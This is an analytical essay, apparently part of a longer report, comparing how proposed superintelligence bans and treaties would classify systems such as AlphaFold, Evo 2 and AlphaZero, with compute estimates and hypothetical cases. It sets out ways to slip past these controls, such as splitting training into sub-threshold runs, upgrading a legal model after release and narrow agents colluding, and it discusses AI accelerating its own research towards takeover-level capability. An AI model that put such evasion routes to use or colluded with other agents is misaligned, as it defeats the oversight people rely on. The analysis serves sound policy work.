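Almost all the definitions exclude systems that outperform people at one kind of task. Chess programs, for example, have been stronger than the best human players for about twenty years, and no one campaigning against superintelligence wants to ban them. But the rules that enforce the bans are stricter about narrow systems. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a laboratory that wanted to repeat the training of today's largest biological models would need an exemption, which either the United States or China could veto.

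### How narrow systems beat people

Stockfish is a free chess engine that searches many moves ahead and uses a small neural network to judge the positions it reaches. AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In a thousand-game chess match, it beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew the rest. Its successor, MuZero, learned the same three games and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules.

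The other systems model biology. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs new proteins. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence. Evo 2 can estimate which mutations are harmful and write new stretches of genome.

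Stockfish and a grandmaster do the same task, so it is easy to say which is better. AlphaFold is harder to compare with people, because biologists don't work out a protein's shape by thought alone. They measure it in a laboratory, which can take months or years, or use software. A biologist tested without tools would score close to zero, while one allowed to use tools could use AlphaFold and match its score.

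Even in games, a superhuman system may have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with a strategy that another program had discovered. KataGo would still outperform all humans on average, but it would not outperform a human who knew that strategy.

### Applying the definitions

| Wording | Stockfish | AlphaZero and MuZero | AlphaFold 2 and 3 | ESM3 and Evo 2 | Reason |
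|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition's context paragraph: essentially all tasks | No | No | No | No | Each does a tiny share of cognitive tasks |
| Press release: most tasks | No | No | No | No | The same |
| Introduction to *A Narrow Path*: all humans combined | No | No | No | No | Humanity can do almost everything else better |
| ControlAI's brief: "general tasks" | No | No | No | No | The tasks are specialised |
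| MIRI's introduction: all tasks | No | No | No | No | One failure is enough |
| MIRI's Article II: could destroy humanity | No | No | No | No | None can plan an attack or carry one out |
| Sanders and Casar's summary: a broad range of tasks | No | Arguable | No | Probably not | Each game might count as a task |
| American bill as Stan reports it: most tasks, or disempowerment | No | No | No | No | Too few tasks, and no means of taking power |
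| ControlAI's draft British bill: damage to national security | No | No | No | No | None can neutralise the authorities |

MuZero is the most borderline case. A prosecutor relying on Sanders and Casar's summary could argue that its three board games and 57 video games are a broad range of tasks. DeepMind could reasonably answer that the games are a single domain, and that it trained a separate network for each game, so no one network could play them all. The second answer works only if "AI" in the bill means a trained network. If it means the method that produced those networks, MuZero qualifies on far more tasks than any game-playing system in the table.

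The American bill's separate list of forbidden traits is a more serious problem for biologists. According to Roll Call, the list includes the capacity to help design biological weapons. AlphaFold can show a drug developer how a molecule binds to a protein, which could also help someone designing a poison. ESM3 and Evo 2 go further by proposing new sequences. Read literally, the list could ban all three systems even if no one judged them superintelligent. ControlAI's British draft avoids this by counting a dangerous skill only if the AI can exercise it with little or no meaningful human direction. That excludes Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences when a researcher asks for them and can't order the chemicals.

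### Counting the operations

An inspector enforcing MIRI's treaty would count operations, whatever the system was for. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips, each of which can perform at most 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total therefore can't have exceeded

64 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹.

That is below 10²², where monitoring begins. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gives a much lower figure in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, puts AlphaFold at a hundred-thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²⁰. AlphaFold 2 would not be monitored on either estimate.

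AlphaFold 2 would also fall below the treaty's hardware limit, which lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so AlphaFold 2's 64 older chips were equivalent to about eight H100s.

The table applies the same method to the other systems. Where only the hardware and training time are known, it gives a range that assumes the chips ran at between a tenth of their maximum speed and all of it, because chips never sustain their maximum speed throughout a run. The figure for Evo 2 uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per piece of training data.

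| System | Basis of the estimate | Operations | Under MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's network | Ordinary graphics cards | Far below 10²² | Free |
| AlphaFold 2 | 64 TPU v3 chips, 11 days | 7.5 × 10²⁰ to 7.5 × 10²¹ | Free |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 first-generation TPUs, 9 hours | 1.5 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²² | Free or monitored |
| AlphaZero, Go | The same chips, 13 days | 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ | Monitored |
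| AlphaFold 3 | 256 A100 chips, about 20 days | 1.4 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion letters | About 1 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| ESM3, largest version | EvolutionaryScale's own figure | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion letters | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without a carve-out |

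The treaty would count AlphaZero's practice games as training, because Article II includes "iterative self-play" in its definition of a training run. Those games used nearly all of AlphaZero's computation and ran on 5,000 chips, while only 16 newer chips adjusted the network. If the treaty counted only the adjustment, even the Go version would fall below 10²². With the games included, a harmless game-playing program would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, unless the Coalition Technical Body exempted such programs.

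The biological models would be harder to accommodate. EvolutionaryScale could bring ESM3 below the prohibition threshold by training it about 7% less, probably with little effect on its quality. The Arc Institute would have to cut Evo 2's training by more than half. Both developers would still need the inspectors' approval and could use only methods on the treaty's approved list. These requirements might delay Evo 2, whose unusual design trains faster than standard ones on very long sequences. A carve-out would permit full-size training, and the treaty gives "medical technology" as an example, but Evo 2 might not qualify because it is a general biology tool that doctors might one day use. A government worried about engineered viruses might well veto the carve-out.

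Existing copies of these models would stay legal under the treaty, but its limit on further training would allow Evo 2 only about 5% as much training as it originally received. Biologists would mostly lose the next generation of models, and they can't say in advance how useful those models would be.

This burden could grow for reasons unrelated to biology. If the compute needed to train general models of a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the Coalition Technical Body might lower its thresholds to match. After one year, monitoring would start at about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a repeat of AlphaFold 2 might need approval. After two years, the prohibition would start at about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the top of the range for AlphaFold 3. A carve-out for all of structural biology would prevent this, but a FLOP count alone doesn't distinguish protein models from conversational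 ones.

The other proposals have higher thresholds. None of the systems reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for both ControlAI's training licence and the American bill's pause. ControlAI's licence for data centres would apply to the hardware used for AlphaZero and Evo 2, but not to the hardware used for AlphaFold 2.

### AlphaFold and the ban on AIs that improve AIs

*A Narrow Path* would place few restrictions on most of these systems. None can break out of its environment, and AlphaFold is one of Miotti's examples of a bounded system. Evo 2 is a less obvious case, because it became good at recognising the mutations that cause breast cancer without being trained specifically to do so. Its developers did exclude the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. This resembles Miotti's suggestion that a developer could bound a general system by proving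 that its training data contained no chemistry. However, someone with a copy of Evo 2 could later try to train it on the missing genomes.

The ban on AIs that improve other AIs would be more likely to catch narrow systems. It forbids using one "found system", a network produced by training rather than written by a programmer, to improve another at machine speed. AlphaZero learned this way. Its network played games against itself, a handwritten program used the results to adjust the network, and the stronger network played the next games. Within about four hours, it went from making random moves to playing better chess than Stockfish.

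AlphaFold 2 also learned partly from another network's predictions. DeepMind trained an early version, used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, and added those predictions to the final version's training data. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 largely on structures that other networks had predicted. Even Stockfish's network learned from positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source imitation of AlphaZero.

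ControlAI could reply that in each case the first network only supplied data, and that a handwritten program made the improvement. But that reasoning would also allow OpenAI to have GPT-4 write the training data for GPT-5, which is close to Miotti's example of what he wants to stop. A better solution would be to exempt cases where both systems are bounded. A chess network that improves another chess network can't start an intelligence explosion, because the result still only plays chess. ControlAI's later British draft would probably allow AlphaZero's self-play, because DeepMind's engineers chose that method themselves.

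### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre separates dangerous from harmless systems by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He defines full AGI as a system high in all three, and calls anything well beyond that superintelligence. He would bar the development of both and encourage what he calls tool AI, which people can control.

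Aguirre counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, among the least problematic AI because it is "capable but narrow and very controllable". His other examples are an auction-bidding program, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and a small language model, which is general but neither capable nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous and somewhat capable but not general. Systems with two of these properties need more care, though he would not prohibit them.

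This approach would not catch any system in the tables, because none combines the three properties. It also explains why a score alone is a poor guide. The petition's definition might forbid a passive system that answered questions on every subject better than any expert. Such a system would have great intelligence and generality, but Aguirre would worry less about it if it really was passive. He admits that keeping it passive may be difficult, because greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and a developer might easily turn the system into an agent.

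Aguirre doesn't offer a way to measure the properties, and his own examples show why one is needed. He classifies chess programs and AlphaFold as narrow but lists MuZero as general-purpose, in the same row as GPT-4. Yet he also defines narrow AI as needing retraining for new tasks, which would make MuZero narrow, because it needed retraining for every game. He seems to have classified MuZero by its method, whereas he classified AlphaGo by what the finished system could do.

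His other description of narrow AI is more useful. Nobody can predict a chess program's next move, or they could play as well as it does, but everyone can predict that it will only play chess. A general model's range of abilities is unpredictable. This is nearly the same idea as Miotti's bounded system, and an examiner could test for it by looking for abilities the developer had not listed. Stockfish and AlphaFold would pass, but Evo 2, which predicts DNA, might not. Aguirre rejects the argument that language models are narrow because they only predict words, since predicting text well requires many skills. Predicting DNA may likewise require many skills in biology, which would make Evo 2 general within that field, though it can't write a letter or book a flight.

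Aguirre's plan would prevent superintelligence with two caps, 10²⁷ FLOP in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second while it runs, because he thinks prohibitions need crisp definitions. The first cap is a thousand times MIRI's Strict Threshold, and the Arc Institute could train Evo 2 about 450 times over before reaching it. He uses the three properties mainly for liability, not to define the hard prohibition. A company whose AI combined all three would have to pay for any harm, even if the company had not been careless. It could return to the ordinary liability rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

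That is a sensible place for a vague line, because a court can examine a real system, and a mistake usually costs money instead of ending a field of research. But Aguirre wants personal criminal liability in some cases, and vagueness would again be a problem there. He concedes that a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. His caps are high, so the plan relies on liability and regulation to discourage what they allow. He would also support *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take more political will. He suggests that an expert AI for virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

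### A general model trained for one science

Developers could combine a chatbot's generality with AlphaFold's specialized skill in one system. *Engineering the future* predicts that under a cap on computation, companies might spend half their budget on a general model and half on making it extremely good at a few tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and nearly human-level at others.

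Suppose a company trains a model, Hazel, that is about as competent as an average professional at most office work and better than any chemist at chemistry. The petition's definition would permit Hazel, because one science is far from essentially all tasks, and so would the looser definition in the press release. Sanders and Casar's summary might forbid Hazel because of its office work, which could meet the "match or exceed" standard over a broad range of tasks even without the advanced chemistry. Under Aguirre's scheme, Hazel's status would depend largely on its autonomy. It would be a tool if it only answered chemists' questions. But if it ran a laboratory for months without supervision, it would have a good deal of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and its developer would struggle to claim that it was narrow.

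Under MIRI's treaty, Hazel's legality would depend on the order of its training. If the company spent 5 × 10²³ FLOP on the general model and then another 5 × 10²³ on chemistry, the second half would be five times the post-training limit. If it mixed the chemistry into a single run from the beginning, the total would be just within the pre-training limit, and inspectors could approve it. Article II separates the two by placing pre-training before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation", but a developer can decide when the adaptation starts. A company that began with DeepSeek's existing V3 model could add training equal to only about 3% of the original.

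The treaty is therefore stricter about specialising a general model than about training a narrow one from scratch. One reason is that Hazel would keep its general abilities, and months of practice at difficult chemistry might improve its reasoning about everything else. Scher and colleagues exempt drug discovery research only if it doesn't advance general capabilities, and the company may not know whether its research has done so until it tests the finished model.

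It could instead use Hazel to train a smaller model that does only chemistry. In this process, called distillation, the small model learns to imitate the large one on a limited set of tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists distillation as one way to restrict an AI to a narrow field, and also recommends allowing it only actions within that field, such as operating a drug-discovery robot. *Engineering the future* notes that companies already distil small, specialised models from large ones to save money. But distillation uses one found system to improve another at machine speed, so ControlAI's ban, read literally, would forbid it. The exemption for bounded systems would help only if it covered cases where the new model is bounded but the original isn't.

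### Does the line hold?

The people behind the proposals all say they want to keep narrow AI. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's first version, seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for peaceful nuclear technology. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls many AI systems benign. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20 years without superintelligence would be a time of enormous change, in which machines take over most labour. That would take much more than chess engines and AlphaFold, so he must expect fairly general systems to remain legal too.

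Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. He argues that physicists need better tools, not an artificial physicist. He accepts that cures for some diseases would arrive later and that this would be a real loss. The size of that loss depends on whether tools like Evo 2 are enough, or whether the hardest problems need a system that can combine many sciences and decide for itself what to try next.

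Some tasks that look narrow require broad knowledge. Small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but *Engineering the future* points out that making a car safe enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. For example, a driver has to guess why a ball has rolled into the road. If other safety-critical jobs are similar, developers working on them will keep asking for more general models, and a regulator who wants safe cars will have a reason to agree.

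Research is even harder to divide into narrow and general. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from a 2017 project on machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Translation is the kind of specific application that their proposed treaty encourages. An official reviewing the project's proposal might have approved it and learned of the general advance only from the results. The treaty could then restrict further work on the idea, but the researchers would already know it.

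Narrow systems might also become general when people connect them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) recommends building collections of narrow AIs instead of a single all-powerful one because each is easier to control, but warns that together they may act as an AGI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that narrow agents could collude. Aguirre is more optimistic and favours combining AI components with ordinary software, so that only the whole is both very general and very capable, and people can follow how the parts work together. But if another AI chooses which component to use and what to do with the answer, the system may have the autonomy that its parts lack and no longer be just a tool.

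MIRI's thresholds apply to each training run, so a company could train a thousand specialised models with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each without needing approval for any of them. Together they would use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the Strict Threshold. If the collection began to resemble a superintelligence, inspectors would have to rely on the treaty's research rules and its general prohibition. Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any AI output and treat connected networks as one system when limiting their speed. His cap could therefore apply to the thousand models together, but their training would use less than a hundredth of the computation he allows.

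## Could a dangerous system fall outside the definitions?

A definition that exempts AlphaFold because it does only one kind of task will also exempt a dangerous system that is equally narrow. The table shows how the main definitions handle this problem and two related ones. It leaves out the licences, thresholds and separate offences that accompany the definitions, some of which would cover systems that the definitions miss.

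| Wording | Superhuman only at AI research | Superhuman only at hacking or biological design | Superhuman except for one ability | Legal, but easy to upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition's context paragraph: essentially all tasks | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Press release: most tasks | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Introduction to *A Narrow Path*: all humans combined | Missed | Missed | Arguable | Missed |
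| MIRI's introduction: all tasks | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MIRI's Article II: could destroy humanity | Arguable | Usually missed | Caught if still able | Missed |
| Sanders and Casar's summary: broad range, or disempowerment | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Caught |
| ControlAI's draft British bill: damage to national security | Arguable | Hacking probably caught | Caught if still able | Missed |

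### An AI that is superhuman only at AI research

Suppose a company builds an AI system called Aspen that does AI research better than any human team but is mediocre at everything else. If an examiner tested it on 100 cognitive tasks, AI research might account for only two or three of them. No score-based definition would therefore cover Aspen, even though it might build the forbidden system within months. Under a harm test, a prosecutor could argue that Aspen is able to destroy humanity because it could build a system that would. Its developer would answer that Aspen could not destroy humanity itself.

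Nothing like Aspen exists yet, but AI companies already get some of the same effect from weaker systems. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

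The main published evidence is an index that merges many tests into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

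A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If computation used to supply half of it and still grows at the old rate, methods must now improve

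(2 − ½) ÷ (1 − ½) = 3 times as fast.

If computation used to supply a third of progress, methods are now improving 2.5 times as fast. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so tripling the output takes nine times the labour. She estimates that labour has sped up four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. But Cotra's model is very simple, and if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give a speed-up in labour of about three times.

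### The developers' own measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its model Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Using Claude to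 grade Claude is a weakness, but a grader's bias alone seems unlikely to explain so large a change in six months.

OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI added that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

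These figures suggest that even a ban on AI that surpasses the best human researchers would come too late to prevent the acceleration. Progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled even though METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers did see "signs of life" of such contributions.

### Why MIRI would stop before AGI

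Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. They expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence, and they think AI that can do this research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A ban that covered only superintelligence would permit the AGI that could build it, and governments would have very little time to react.

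Faster research would also weaken the treaty's thresholds. Scher and colleagues assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If methods improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast as that, then after one year a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that previously needed 16 to 27 times as much computation. The treaty restricts such research, but a secret project could still use existing models to help with it.

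Forecasts have not reliably predicted when this point will arrive. Scher and colleagues cite median predictions of 2028 to 2033 for the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI R&D to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Setting the limit early allows for such errors.

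However, drawing the line early could also rule out automated researchers that might work on safety. OpenAI gives safety research as one of its reasons for building them, along with cheaper AI and better defences against dangerous agents. Someone who expects several years between AI that matches human researchers and AI that surpasses everyone might see those years as the best chance to learn how to control it. MIRI's drafters doubt that developers will solve the problem in time, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

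### Hacking and biological design

The petition's definition would not cover a system that was superhuman at hacking and ordinary at everything else, however much damage it could do. OpenAI's internal rules, by contrast, treat a single dangerous ability as enough reason for restrictions. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company moved work on Astra to more secure research environments. It did not need to decide whether Astra was a superintelligence to do so.

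Harm tests are more likely to cover an AI that acts on its own. An AI that could break into power stations and military networks without help might meet the British definition, and perhaps the American one if it could undermine the government. A system that designs a virus on request is less likely to meet any of these tests, because a person must still decide to make and release the virus. The American list of precursors would cover that system. ControlAI's precursor skills would cover it only if it needed little or no human direction, and MIRI's treaty would allow anyone to train it freely with less than 10²² FLOP.

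MIRI finds this gap tolerable. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI as a tool, even if it caused an unprecedented catastrophe. They are more afraid of AI that stops being a passive tool and takes power permanently. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic would need a different or additional law.

### One missing ability

Suppose a system called Willow outperforms every specialist by a wide margin on 94 of an examiner's 100 tasks. It fails the other six because they require chemistry, which its developer kept out of the training data. If "essentially all" means at least 95, the petition would not prohibit Willow. Willow also falls outside the definition in MIRI's introduction, which requires all 100. Yet it could still hack, persuade, plan a war and design its successor, and it could hire a chemist for the work it can't do itself.

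Under these definitions, it doesn't matter which ability a system lacks. Leaving out chemistry at least makes some weapons harder to build, but a developer who cared mainly about sales would leave out something customers wouldn't miss, such as judging poetry. ControlAI's rule against unbounded AIs gives developers a better incentive, because they can satisfy it only by ruling out dangerous abilities.

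Lowering the task range to "most" would cover Willow, since its developer would then have to make it weak at about half the tasks to avoid the ban. Drafters could instead borrow from Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which since 2013 has let officials cancel the tax advantages of contrived arrangements. A ban could likewise disregard any weakness that a developer had created to avoid the ban. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove the developer's motive, because keeping chemistry out of the training data is also a sensible safety measure.

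### One cheap modification

A customer might restore Willow's chemistry through further training. Under MIRI's treaty, up to a week of further training on sixteen H100 chips needs no approval. If that was enough to turn Willow into a superintelligence, the result would violate Article I, but the original developer, which might have supplied 99% of the computation, could say that it had released a legal model. A model can also be upgraded without training. Someone could connect it to laboratory equipment or let it work longer on each answer, and neither would count towards a training threshold.

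The clause on easy modification in Sanders and Casar's summary is the only wording in the table that would ban a model because of what a customer could turn it into. ControlAI's application licence instead puts the duty on whoever makes a licensed model more capable. This is fairer to the original developer, but it does little good if anyone can download the model and modify it in private.

The American clause has a different weakness, because how easily a model can be modified changes over time. If AI agents get better at AI research, they will also get better at upgrading other models. A model that only a large laboratory could improve when it was released might be easy to improve a year later, and would then become illegal even though it had not changed.

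### What it costs to close the gaps

Drafters can close most of these gaps by banning the steps that lead to superintelligence. Nuclear inspectors take a similar approach to uranium. A country that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a rule that applied only to finished bombs would come too late. Supporters of a ban on automated AI research can likewise argue that a rule that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late.

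But nobody can measure AI research as precisely as inspectors can measure uranium enrichment. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's latest survey of public models *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Anthropic's own safety policy shows how contentious such a line can be. Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. In the public version of a document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of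 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Such disagreements have few consequences under a voluntary policy, but someone's liberty could depend on them under a criminal law.

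Critics of precursor bans could also cite METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR thought that Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A law triggered by such a threshold could have banned models that neither the company nor its reviewer considered very dangerous. It would also have restricted much ordinary work, since AI collaborates in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development. ControlAI's British draft is more selective because it allows AI to take part in research that a person approves stage by stage. Much of the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads might then remain legal, provided that supervisors actually review the plans before approving them.

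A narrower ban might only move the work to other models. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computation for reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. This is one week at one company, but it suggests that a ban on named abilities would shift computation to models just outside the ban, and that those models would improve. Supporters of a ban can cite this as a reason to widen it, and critics can cite it as evidence that each extension will lead to another.

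The two sides disagree most about how much time would separate automated research from superintelligence. Cotra warns in a subtitle that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. If the extrapolation is right, a law that applies only once a system is superintelligent is nearly useless. If a shortage of chips or good ideas stretches the interval to five years, governments could let automated researchers work on medicine and safety for much of that time and still call a halt before superintelligence.

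## Do speed, collective and quality superintelligence need separate treatment?

A company can get more out of an automated AI researcher by running it faster or running many copies at once, without retraining it or making it cleverer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated speed, numbers and better thinking as three different ways for a system to far exceed human intelligence. Most of the proposed bans use a verb such as "outperform" or "exceed" and don't specify which of these ways they cover.

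### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A dropped teacup would appear to it to take hours to reach the floor, so Bostrom expected it to prefer working with digital objects.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". He thought that increasing the world's population by half would come nowhere near this. His example was a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Unlike his 1998 definition, the 2014 one allows for collectives,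 but it still excludes all existing ones.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compared the gap to the one between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Elephants probably have more raw computing power than people do, so he attributed the difference to how human brains work rather than their size.

Bostrom argued that each form could eventually build the other two, so their "indirect reach" is the same. They differ in what they can do directly. Speed helps most with long chains of dependent steps, and collective superintelligence helps with problems that can be divided up. Quality may be the most powerful form, since there might be problems that no number of ordinary minds could solve. Bostrom doubted, for example, that an office full of hack writers could have written *In Search of Lost Time*. If he is right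 about indirect reach, a ban that misses one form may only delay the other two.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, questions whether collective superintelligence is a separate form. A fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can by doing the parts one after another, without having to coordinate, but a group can't always match a fast mind. A person who thinks and types ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once will be only a little quicker than one. A group does benefit from varied knowledge, according to the notes, though a fast mind could also try varied approaches.

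Three hypothetical systems help compare the definitions. Maple is a typical adult's mind running 1,000 times faster. Poplar is a million copies of one model, each about as good as an average professional in any field. Cedar is a single mind that works at human speed but thinks far better than anyone alive.

| Wording | Maple (speed) | Poplar (collective) | Cedar (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition's context paragraph and press release: outperform all humans | Depends on the time limit | Arguable if the copies count as one system, otherwise no | Yes |
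| Introduction to *A Narrow Path*: all humans combined | No | Unlikely | Arguable |
| ControlAI's brief: human intelligence in general tasks | Arguable | Yes, against a typical person | Yes |
| MIRI's introduction: smarter at all tasks | Doubtful, since faster may not mean smarter | No, since some tasks don't divide | Yes |
| MIRI's Article II: could destroy humanity | Arguable | Arguable | Probably |
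| Sanders and Casar's summary: match or exceed | Yes, against a typical adult | Yes, against a typical adult | Yes |
| American bill as Stan reports it: exceed in most domains | Depends on the time limit | Yes, against a typical adult | Yes |
| ControlAI's draft British bill: damage to national security | Arguable | Probably | Probably |

### Does "outperform" include speed?

Maple does a year of thinking in under nine hours. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that outperforms all humans, but it doesn't specify how long either side may take. With no time limit, Maple will draft a contract about as well as a typical adult, and a good lawyer will do better. If the contract is due in three hours, Maple has the equivalent of 125 days, long enough to learn some contract law first. If it is due in one second, Maple will win because the lawyer can't finish reading the question.

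Under the one-second rule, ordinary chatbots would also outperform all humans at most written work. A drafter who wants speed to count therefore has to set a time limit, or the definition will cover almost everything. The obvious limit is the time a competent person would normally take.

Genewein and colleagues include time in their description of superintelligence. The system should outperform a very large group of experts and also finish the same tasks in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This extra requirement narrows the definition. Maple would fail because its work is no better than an expert's, and a system that made astonishing discoveries at the pace of an ordinary laboratory would fail because it is too slow. To cover Maple, a drafter would have to make speed an alternative, so that a system qualifies if it produces either better results in the same time or equally good results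 in far less.

Speed matters less in some fields than in others. A mind like Maple's can't make cells grow faster or bring an election forward. But software development, hacking and much of AI research take place almost entirely on computers, although a fast AI researcher would still have to wait for training runs. All three are among the abilities that worry the drafters most.

Harm tests account for speed without a time limit. For each day a government spends preparing a defence, Maple has nearly three years to plan a way around it. Its developer might argue that ordinary thoughts at high speed are not the "superhuman cognitive performance" that MIRI's Article II requires, but a court would probably treat speed as part of performance. It is less clear that one ordinary adult could work out how to destroy humanity, however much time they had. If Maple can't, Article II permits it, which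 is the right result for a law concerned only with extinction.

### One model, one copy or the whole deployment

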